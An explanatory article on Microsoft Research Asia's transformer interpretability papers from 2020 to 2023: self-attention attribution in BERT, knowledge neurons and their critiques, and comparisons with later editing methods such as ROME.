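# Microsoft Research Asia's transformer interpretability papers, 2020 to 2023

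## Who wrote these papers, and how does self-attention attribution work?

The transformer, a stack of neural network layers, is the design behind BERT, GPT and nearly every large language model since. Between 2020 and 2023, a small group at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing wrote three papers on transformers as part of interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The first traces a model's prediction to connections between words. The second traces a recalled fact, such as the capital of Ireland, to a handful of internal values. The third argues that in-context learning, where a model does a new task from a few examples in its prompt, amounts to a hidden form of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a network. The models in the papers are very small by the standards of 2026.

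### The group and the papers

Li Dong and Furu Wei wrote all three papers with student interns. The papers give only "Microsoft Research" as an address, but Microsoft Research lists Wei as a manager in the Natural Language Computing group of its Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia. Dong began a three-year internship there in 2012 with Wei as his mentor, took a doctorate at Edinburgh, and returned to the group as a researcher in 2018, according to Microsoft Research's Chinese-language profile *“论文奖项高产户”董力的自我修养* (2021).

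Yaru Hao of Beihang University led the first paper, *Self-Attention Attribution* (2021), while she was an intern at Microsoft. Her co-authors were Dong, Wei and Ke Xu. The paper came out in April 2020 and appeared at AAAI-21, a large general AI conference. AAAI (2021) gave it an honorable mention for the Outstanding Paper Award, which Microsoft and AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2021 best paper winners* (2021) both call "Best Paper Runner Up". The AIhub article lists three runners-up and dates the announcement to 4 February 2021.

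The second paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), by Dai, Dong and colleagues, appeared at ACL 2022, the main conference in computational linguistics. Damai Dai led it as an intern from Peking University, where two co-authors, Zhifang Sui and Baobao Chang, were also based. Hao's listed affiliation was by then Microsoft. Dai also led the third paper, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), by Dai, Sun and colleagues, which appeared in the Findings of ACL in 2023. Its new authors are Yutao Sun of Tsinghua University and Shuming Ma of Microsoft.

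### What happens inside BERT

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (768 in the model BERT-base), and every layer of the network revises those lists. BERT-base has 12 layers, each with two modules.

The attention module moves information between tokens. It consists of attention heads, 12 per layer in BERT-base, and each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of tokens: how much should token *i* take from token *j*? For head *h* these weights form a square table,

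$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $Q_h$ and $K_h$ are two learned transformations of the tokens' lists and *d* is their length. The softmax function makes every weight positive and makes each row add up to 1, so a head always hands out exactly one unit of attention per token. The feed-forward module comes next. It processes each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 intermediate values and then shrinking them back.

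Google released BERT in 2018, having trained it to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Researchers then finetune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of their task. For classification, the input starts with a special marker token, and a small classifier computes the answer from that token's final list of numbers. Attention is the only module that carries information from one token to another, so anything in the sentence that affects the answer has to reach the marker token through attention.

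In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, for example whether a large weight from the marker token to "terrible" shows why the model called the film review negative. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in recurrent text models (an older design) often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that quite different weights could yield nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter argued in response, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that weights constructed afterwards to preserve a prediction are poor evidence about the weights a model actually learned, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation.

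Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had already raised a simpler worry in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, that attention is only one of several routes by which an input can influence an output. The reverse problem also arises in a transformer, since a head can put a large weight on a token whose content makes no difference downstream. The weight measures how much information moves but not whether that information matters.

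Hao and colleagues still used attention weights for explanation, but scored each weight by its effect on the output. They calculated these scores with integrated gradients, a method proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues.

### Integrated gradients

The obvious measure of an input's effect is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input, but it can miss inputs that matter. For example, the function F(a) = min(1, 2a) rises from 0 to 1 as *a* goes from 0 to 0.5 and is flat after that. At a = 1 the gradient is 0, so a gradient method attributes none of the output to *a*, even though setting *a* to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The literature calls this saturation. It occurs in practice with confident classifiers, because small changes to their inputs barely change a probability that is already close to 1.

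The remedy is to stop measuring at a single point. One picks a baseline that stands for the absence of the input, walks in a straight line from the baseline to the actual value, and adds up the gradients on the way. For a function F of several inputs, with actual input *x* and baseline *x′*, the credit of input *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

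In the example, the baseline is 0. The gradient is 2 over the first half of the walk and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and *a* receives full credit.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. With 20 points in the example, nine lie on the slope, ten on the plateau and one on the corner, so the sum is between 0.9 and 1.0, depending on how the software treats the corner. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, though a strongly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

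They also suggest checking the computed credits against a property of integrated gradients called completeness, which means that the credits of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. If the computed credits don't add up to this difference, one takes more steps.

Completeness fixes the total but does not fully determine how to divide it. For example, when F = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line, so it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none. Shapley–Shubik, a method from the economics of cost sharing, averages over the different orders in which the inputs could be switched on and gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They also offered a proof that the straight line is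 special, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They then derive uniqueness afresh, within a class of methods, from several different sets of axioms. Users may therefore find that two reasonable methods disagree about which of two cooperating parts deserves the credit, even though neither method is wrong.

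### From inputs to connections

Integrated gradients was designed for inputs such as pixels and words. Self-attention attribution, or AttAttr, applies it to the attention weights inside the network. Fix a sentence and one layer, and write F(A) for the probability that a finetuned BERT gives to a class, as a function of that layer's attention weights A = [A₁, …, A₁₂]. The scores for head *h* are

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha ,$$

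where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The result is a table of the same shape as the attention table, with one score for each pair of tokens.

The baseline here is zero attention. At α = 0 no token in the layer takes anything from any token. The layer still works after a fashion, since a transformer adds the attention module's output to what each token already carries, and without that output the tokens simply pass through unmixed. As α rises to 1 all the connections in the layer fade in together, in proportion, until they reach their actual strengths. In practice Hao and colleagues used the 20-step sum

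$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) \approx \frac{A_h}{20} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial F\left(\tfrac{k}{20}A\right)}{\partial A_h},$$

which is at the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. To cover every layer of BERT-base for one sentence takes 12 × 20 = 240 gradient computations.

Suppose a head gives some token a weight of 0.6 on the final full stop and 0.1 on the word "not". If the average gradient along the path is 0 for the full stop and 3 for "not", the scores are 0 and 0.3, so the connection with the larger attention weight gets the lower score. Scores can also be negative, when a connection makes the class in question less likely.

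By completeness, the scores for every head and every pair of tokens in a layer sum to F(A) − F(0), the change in probability between the layer with no attention and the layer with its actual attention. Each score is a share of that total. It does not in general equal the change from deleting that connection alone, because the method computes scores by increasing all the layer's connections from zero together.

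### Pruning heads, drawing trees and fooling the model

The experiments used BERT-base, finetuned on four classification tasks. The most prominent is MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and labels the second as following from the first (entailment), contradicting it, or neither. The others are RTE, a smaller entailment task; MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases; and SST-2, in which it judges whether a film review is positive.

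Hao and colleagues removed attention heads step by step, ranking them once by attribution score and once by average attention weight. Removing the heads with the highest attribution scores damaged the model much more than removing those with the highest attention weights. This bears directly on the 2019 dispute because it shows that the integral added information the raw weights lacked, at least at the level of whole heads.

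They then used the ranking to prune heads. They scored each head by taking the largest score in its table for each held-out example and averaging these values. On MNLI, keeping only 10% of heads (about 14 of 144) gave about 60% accuracy, against about 40% with the Taylor method. The Taylor method multiplies attention weights by the gradient at their actual values, so it is roughly AttAttr with the integral reduced to its endpoint. MNLI has three classes, so random guessing would score about 33%, and the Taylor method's 40% means that its ranking kept little of what the task needs. Saturation would explain the gap between the two methods, though the experiment cannot prove that it does.

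The paper's claim that the unimportant heads "can be pruned with marginal performance degradation" holds only for moderate pruning. A fall to 60% accuracy on MNLI is a large loss for a model that normally scores above 80%.

Heads that scored high in importance on one task also tended to score high on similar tasks. This suggests that finetuning on related tasks uses the same mechanisms, many of them probably already present after BERT's original training. A ranking of the heads for one task is therefore a fair first guess for a similar one.

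The second use is a diagram called an attribution tree. Summing the scores of all 12 heads in a layer gives each pair of tokens one score for that layer. A good tree has a high total score and few edges. Searching through every possible tree would take too long, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts at the top layer with the marker token as the root and attaches the tokens whose connections to it score above a set fraction of the layer's maximum. It then moves down one layer at a time, doing the same for the tokens already in the tree, until it reaches the input words. The finished tree shows which words combined at which layer as the model formed its prediction.

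It's hard to know how far to trust such trees, because there is no correct tree to compare them with, and a greedy search can miss a weak edge that leads to strong ones further down. They seem most useful as a source of guesses to test by other means.

The researchers also took a few words from high-scoring connections and inserted them into other inputs, which cut accuracy on MNLI's entailment class from 82.87% to 0.8%. A model that fails this easily must rely much more on matches between particular words in the two sentences than on what the sentences mean.

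### How far the evidence goes

All of these tests come from the paper that introduced the method, and they cover one model of about 110 million parameters on four classification tasks. None involves a model that generates text. The pruning results support the ranking of whole heads, but the trees display single connections between two words, which is a finer level of detail. AttAttr also gives no credit to the feed-forward modules, which hold most of the parameters in each layer.

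Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal", and zero attention does that. But each row of a real attention table adds up to 1, while at the point α on AttAttr's path it adds up to α. Such tables never occur when BERT is in use, so every gradient in the sum except the last comes from a network in a state it was never trained for. Those gradients may be informative, or they may partly reflect how a network behaves when it is disrupted. The pruning experiments can't show which is true, because deleting heads also puts the model in an unfamiliar state. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar difficulty, as they could think of no empirical test that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the perturbation.

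Later work on connections inside models has mostly used a different baseline. Much of it looks for circuits, which are small subnetworks that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. The direct way to find one is activation patching, which involves running the model on a prompt, replacing the signal on one connection with its value from a slightly different prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. This is slow, because even GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 32,491 connections between its components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from a single gradient. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

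A single gradient brings back saturation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the gradient along a path, and called the result EAP-IG. For a connection from component *u* to component *v* the score is

$$S_{u \to v} = (b_u - a_u) \cdot \bar{g}_v, \qquad \bar{g}_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\big(q + \tfrac{k}{m}(p - q)\big),$$

where $a_u$ and $b_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the original and the altered prompt, *p* and *q* are those two prompts as lists of numbers, *L* is a loss, and $\bar{g}_v$ is the average gradient of that loss with respect to what *v* receives. They found m = 5 steps enough.

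EAP-IG resembles AttAttr, but it scores the flow between two components, such as a head and a later feed-forward module, rather than between two tokens within a head. It also starts from a real prompt instead of zero attention. For "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", the baseline is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Both ends of the path are therefore ordinary text, even if the blends in between are not. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that setting activations to zero can push a model outside its normal range and break it, even when the deleted part was unimportant. The warning is about deleting components, but it applies with some force to AttAttr's path from zero attention.

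Their test was also stricter. They kept a small set of connections, fed every other connection its value from the altered prompt, and measured how much of the original behaviour survived. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG matched or outperformed those from EAP, although activation patching, which is slow, sometimes beat both. This is good evidence that integrating gradients helps when scoring connections inside a transformer, but it supports AttAttr only indirectly because the baseline, path and connections are all different.

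EAP-IG has since become a common tool. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to find which part of a model to change when editing its knowledge, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) both describe it in their studies of how consistent circuits are. Some saturation remains, and *EAP-GP* (2025) tries to reduce it further. These works trace the integral to Sundararajan and colleagues, so their similarity to AttAttr is better explained by a shared source than by AttAttr's influence.

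Dai and colleagues, from the same group, write that Hao's paper inspired their knowledge attribution method. Their method takes the same integral from zero, also in 20 steps, and applies it to the intermediate values of the feed-forward modules.

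## What are knowledge neurons, and what did the original experiments show?

BERT-base computes 36,864 of these intermediate values for each token, and each counts as a neuron. Dai and colleagues looked for the few neurons that make the model answer "Dublin" when a prompt asks for the capital of Ireland. They searched the feed-forward modules because of a paper published four months earlier.

### The feed-forward module as a memory

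In that paper, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that a feed-forward module works like a lookup table. The module has two grids of learned numbers, each with one row per neuron. Call neuron *i*'s row in the first grid its key, $k_i$, and its row in the second grid its value, $v_i$. For a token whose current list of numbers is *x*, the module computes (leaving out constant terms)

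$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the token matches the key, and the function $f$ turns negative products into zero or nearly zero. The result, $f(x \cdot k_i)$, is the neuron's activation, which determines how much of the value $v_i$ the module adds to its output.

This interpretation comes only from the algebra and would apply equally to a network of random numbers. Geva and colleagues therefore tested whether the keys and values in a trained model are interpretable. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles to predict the next word. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average.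 In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 more of them concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the passage that best matched the value's key. In the lower layers, it almost never was. In the upper layers, the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the great majority of values still failed the test.

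A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. So even on this account, a prediction is usually a blend of hundreds of entries, and it's not obvious that we should be able to trace a fact to four or five of them.

Researchers still use the key-value view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons with the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into readable parts.

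### From a blank to a few neurons

Dai and colleagues write a fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and test it with a fill-in-the-blank query: "The capital of Ireland is ___". They then score every neuron at the position of the blank. If $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and P(w) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has activation *w*, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha .$$

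In the 2022 version of the paper, a neuron passes the first filter if its score is more than 0.2 times the highest score for that query. Many of the neurons that pass have little to do with Ireland. Some may respond to the query's grammar or to the word "capital".

The second step uses paraphrases to remove neurons that respond to a prompt's wording rather than to the fact it expresses. Prompts such as "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" and "Ireland's capital is Dublin", each with the answer blanked out, express the same fact in different words. A neuron that responds to wording should score high on only some of them, so Dai and colleagues keep only neurons that pass the first step on a large enough share of the prompts. They adjust that share until an average of 2 to 5 neurons per fact remain. The remaining neurons are the fact's knowledge neurons, and the Dublin fact has two.

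The paraphrases come from PARAREL, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each of 38 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth". Dai and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four templates, leaving 34 relations and 27,738 facts. They found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, largely because they had tuned the filter to give between 2 and 5.

Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, against 0.09 for two facts with different relations. So the method separates "capital of" from "born in" better than it separates Dublin from Paris. Since a fact has about four neurons and shares more than one with another fact of the same relation, some of them are probably tied to the relation rather than to the individual fact. One of Dublin's two neurons may well help BERT name other capitals too.

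An example in the first version of the paper, from April 2021, suggests the same thing. Neuron 1122 in layer 10 appears there both for (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku) and for the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, which is Vienna. Both answers are capital cities, so this neuron may promote the names of capitals whatever the question, though two cases are too few to establish that.

### What the score measures

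The formula has a consequence that Dai and colleagues don't mention. As published, it changes one neuron and leaves the rest of the network to respond as usual. By the chain rule, $\bar{w}_i$ times the gradient is the rate at which P changes with α, so the integral simply adds up the whole change:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0).$$

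This is the completeness property for a single input. Suppose BERT normally gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, and 0.40 when the neuron is set to zero. The neuron's score is then exactly 0.10, which one could also find by switching the neuron off once, without any gradients.

This matters because, in the paper's main experiment, switching off the knowledge neurons makes the correct answer less likely. If the formula describes what the researchers ran, they had selected the neurons for having this effect, so a fall in the probability was close to guaranteed. The experiment doesn't exactly repeat the selection, because it switches off several neurons together and their effects need not add up.

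The software probably scales a whole layer at once, as AttAttr does, rather than one neuron at a time. Dai and colleagues report that finding the neurons for one fact took 13.3 seconds on average, with nine prompts and 20 steps. Scaling each of the 36,864 neurons separately would need 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million, gradient computations. That is half a million per second, far more than the single graphics processor used in the first version's experiments could do. Scaling a layer at a time needs only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160. If so, a single neuron's score only approximates the effect of switching it off alone, and the suppression experiment is a somewhat more independent test, though still not a very demanding one.

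### Switching neurons off and turning them up

In the 2022 version, setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so if a model gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, setting the neurons to zero would lower it to about 0.35. Most of what BERT needs to answer correctly is evidently outside these neurons.

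The comparisons are more informative than the fall itself. In the 2021 version, the same manipulation barely affected a randomly chosen unrelated fact, whose probability fell by 0.39% under suppression and 0.15% under doubling. The neurons therefore matter much more for their own fact than for others, which the selection rule did not guarantee. *knowledge-neurons*, an independent replication on a close relative of the same model, got similar results, with a somewhat larger effect on unrelated facts. The 2022 version also tested neurons chosen only for their high activation, and switching them off made little difference. So the attribution scores find something that raw activation misses, much as AttAttr's scores did for attention heads.

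| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 50 per relation | 27,738 in total |
| First cut, as a share of the top score | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Knowledge neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Effect of zeroing them on the correct answer | −37.03% | −29.03% |
| Effect of doubling them | +46.42% | +31.17% |
| Test of fact updating | three examples | success rate of 34.4% |

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to the fact in ordinary prose, outside the templates used to find them, using sentences collected with the Bing search engine. In the Ireland and Dublin example, some sentences contained both names, with "Dublin" blanked out. Others contained only Ireland, with a random word blanked out, and a third set was random. The average activation was 0.485 for sentences with both names, 0.019 for those with only the first and −0.018 for the random ones.

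The gap is large, but the control sentences don't state the fact, and their missing word usually isn't a city. A neuron that only helped BERT produce the names of capitals would show the same gap. A fairer control is a sentence that contains both names but says something else about them, and the 2021 version includes a few. The neurons for one fact had an average activation of 9.40 on "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" and 0.54 on "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan". In this case, at least, the neurons responded to the relation as well as to the names. But the paper shows such pairs only for selected facts, and only the sentences with the highest and lowest activations.

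### Rewriting and erasing facts

If a knowledge neuron's value really holds the answer, then changing the value should change what BERT says. To turn "Dublin" into another answer, Dai and colleagues alter the value of each knowledge neuron for the fact:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \lambda_1 t + \lambda_2 t' ,$$

where *t* is the embedding of the old answer, the list of numbers by which the model represents that word, and *t′* is the embedding of the new one. The instructions for *knowledge-neurons*, the code that Dai, Dong and colleagues released (the replication has the same name), give the two multipliers as 1 and 8. The edit should work because BERT chooses its answer by comparing the final list of numbers at the blank with the embedding of every word. Each time the neuron fires, it now pushes that list towards the new word.

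The 2022 version tests this on facts that BERT already predicts correctly, trying to replace each answer with a different one of the same type, such as another city. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of all cases, including the 34.4% in which it became the intended one. Making the same change to randomly chosen neurons never produced the intended answer.

That comparison shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it's a weak test. A neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing to the output, whatever its value contains, and a random sample will include many such neurons. A better comparison would use random neurons that are strongly active at the blank.

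The second edit removes a whole relation. Dai and colleagues chose four kinds of personal information because they had privacy in mind. For each relation, they zeroed the values of the 20 neurons that turned up for the most facts. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct words. The table also includes accuracies from the 2021 version, which used between 6 and 27 neurons per relation and replaced their values with the embedding of BERT's "unknown word" token.

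| Erased relation | Accuracy before and after (2021) | Perplexity on that relation (2022) | Perplexity on other relations (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2.62% to 1.08% | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 43.33% to 26.44% | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 1.09% to 0.55% | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 32.40% to 12.80% | +141.2% | +10.1% |

Erasing the neurons mainly damages the intended relation, which is probably the strongest evidence in the paper that they are specialised. Erasure is much less convincing as a way to protect privacy. BERT originally got only 2.62% of birthplaces and 1.09% of occupations right, so there was very little to erase. It was much more accurate on citizenship, but the first version of the edit left more than half of those correct answers in place.

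Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. They tested only fill-in-the-blank queries with one-word answers, and only facts that can be written as a triple, while most text conveys knowledge less directly. They ran all the experiments on BERT-base, and they leave open whether a model can reason with the facts it stores.

### How alignment researchers received the paper

In May 2021, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment, recommended the paper's first version on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where many researchers in that field discuss new work. He called it "probably the most exciting machine learning paper I've read so far this year". He was most struck that one could change a model's answer just by adding and subtracting word embeddings. But he thought erasing relations might be more useful for safety, because if the method scaled up, developers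 might be able to remove a model's knowledge of humans, for example, or stop an agent from modelling the future.

Hubinger later added "Maybe not" to his praise and pointed readers to a sceptical comment by "Paul", almost certainly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano accepted that interfering with about six neurons could disrupt the recall of a fact, but he doubted most of what people might infer from this. Switching the neurons off reduced the probability of the correct answer by only about 40%, so they could not hold everything the model knew about the question. Even a larger drop would not show that the knowledge was stored there, because a system can also fail when a part it merely depends on is damaged.

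Christiano also doubted that the neurons served only their own fact. Removing just 0.02% or so of the neurons caused a 0.4% loss on unrelated facts. He estimated that removing 10% at the same rate would cut the probability of correct answers by a factor of 50, although models trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, should tolerate losing that many. His figure looks too high, since compounding a 0.39% loss about 600 times gives a factor of roughly 11. BERT's dropout also acts on the output of the feed-forward module, not on these neurons. Both points weaken his objection, but the loss is still larger than the paper's phrase "almost unaltered" suggests.

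Christiano was harshest about fact editing. The 2021 version supported it with three examples and no measurements. BERT's answer changed from Microsoft to Apple for Steve Jobs's employer, from English to French for Haiti's official language, and from English to Python for the language the software CherryPy was written in. All three edits corrected a mistake, and Christiano pointed out that the model had probably already given the right answer a good deal of probability. He also argued that adding a word's embedding to the value of any active neuron should make that word more likely, even if the neuron had nothing to do with the fact.

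He suspected that searching directly for neurons whose removal did harm would work at least as well as the attribution method, and that attribution was perhaps a slightly noisy version of that search. The derivation above confirms this exactly for a single neuron scaled alone.

Hubinger conceded much of this, but replied that finding even the first 40% of where a model stores a fact would be progress, and that every objection was testable. He also thought it significant that single neurons had worked at all, since a network could easily have spread each fact over combinations of many neurons. Among other readers, one thought that Geva and colleagues offered better, though not conclusive, evidence for the key-value view. Another doubted that anyone could list everything a safe model ought not to know. A third cited *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a paper from the same month, which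 found that many neurons seem to represent one clear concept on one dataset and a quite different concept on another.

The 2022 version answers some of these complaints, though the comments may not have prompted the changes. It measures how often fact editing works, and it tests the harder direction, from a right answer to a wrong one. Its erasing experiment uses zeros instead of the "unknown word" embedding, which Christiano had suspected of damaging the model more broadly. Editing succeeds 34.4% of the time, so the three examples were not flukes, but it fails about twice as often as it works. Success means only that BERT fills the blank with the new word, which does not show that it has come to treat another city as Ireland's capital.

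## Do knowledge neurons store facts, and did they make models editable?

Dai and colleagues could make BERT give a chosen wrong answer about a third of the time. Ten months after the first version of their paper, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and it rarely failed at a similar task. ROME also changes feed-forward modules, but it treats a layer's neurons as a whole instead of picking out individual ones.

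### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues first located facts with a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the model's internal values. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the answer wrong, and restored the original values in one place at a time. If restoring the values in one place brings back "Seattle", that place carries information about the fact. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a run of ten middle-layer feed-forward modules at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention modules at the same token.

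The edit changes one middle layer. Let *W* be the module's second grid of numbers, which turns the activations of all its neurons into an output. ROME takes as its key, $k_*$, the whole pattern of activations that the subject's name produces, averaged over several contexts. It then searches for an output, $v_*$, that makes the model give the new answer, and sets

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

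Multiplying out gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the subject now triggers the new answer. The matrix *C* summarises the activation patterns that Wikipedia text produces, and including it minimises the disturbance to other stored patterns.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to compare editing methods. It contains 21,919 false statements to which models assign low probability, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives their results, in percent, on 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so a low value in any column makes the overall score low.

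| | New answer more probable than old | Same, for paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the old answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The knowledge-neuron edit did little better than no edit. The comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because Meng and colleagues searched for good finetuning settings but used the default settings for the knowledge-neuron edit. They ran that edit with *knowledge-neurons*, a library from the research group EleutherAI that extends the method from BERT to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

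A second comparison, in *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gave similar results. It measured reliability, the share of edits after which a model gives the new answer. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the knowledge-neuron edit reached 22.51% in T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and 11.34% in GPT-J (6 billion). On CounterFact it reached 47.86% in T5-XL and 1.66% in GPT-J. ROME scored above 99% in GPT-J on both datasets. In T5-XL, the knowledge-neuron edit changed more than four-fifths of the answers to unrelated ZsRE questions, so its low reliability wasn't simply because the edit was too weak. Yao and colleagues also relied on EleutherAI's defaults. They describe the procedure both as adding word embeddings to the neurons' values and as doubling their activations, which are two different interventions in the original paper, so it's not quite clear which one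 they tested. Even so, these results make the method a poor choice for editing a large model.

ROME often fails to update facts that depend on the one it edits. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also give the Boston area, not Dublin, as the place where that person studied. In GPT-J, ROME passed tests of this kind only 50.91% of the time. It handled about ten edits in a row, but its performance had deteriorated by the hundredth.

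### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's success looked like good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could correctly complete, then used ROME to edit each one at various layers. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best at the layers where tracing locates it.

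They did not find that edits worked better where tracing effects were stronger. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with strong tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

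Hase and colleagues tested finetuning as well as ROME, and tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. That left plenty for the tracing results to explain, but they never added more than 3.2 points. The wider tests matter because ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so its results alone might have left almost nothing to explain.

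They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact although only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They experimented on whole layers and did not test the attribution method behind knowledge neurons, but the same reasoning applies to it. If an edit can install a new answer in a layer that never held the old one, a successful edit doesn't show where the old answer was stored. Dai and colleagues' edits would therefore be weak evidence about storage even if they had all worked.

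### Neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged the theory itself, which they call the knowledge neuron thesis. It holds that a model recalls facts from its feed-forward weights as if from a key-value memory, and that one can control the facts by changing those weights. They asked whether Dai and colleagues' method would also find neurons for something nobody would call a fact.

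They chose determiner-noun agreement in English, which "Carl cures those horses" follows and "Carl cures that horses" violates. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. For each of 283 determiner-noun combinations, they put the combination into 1,000 different sentences, used those sentences in place of paraphrases, and ran the knowledge-neuron search on BERT.

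One neuron in layer 9 (counting from 0) turned up for every combination with "these" or "those", and one in layer 10 turned up for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of combinations with "that". The first never turned up for the singular words, nor the second for the plural ones. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made plural words outside the search, such as "both" and "several", less likely and most singular ones more likely. So the neuron seems to have a real and fairly general connection with plurals.

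These grammar neurons sit in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Niu and colleagues also measured how concentrated the two kinds are and got results in the same range, including with a measure that needs no adjustable thresholds. But switching off the grammar neurons rarely changed BERT's choice. Even in the most affected set of sentences, its preference for the grammatical determiner fell only from 100% to 94.8% of cases.

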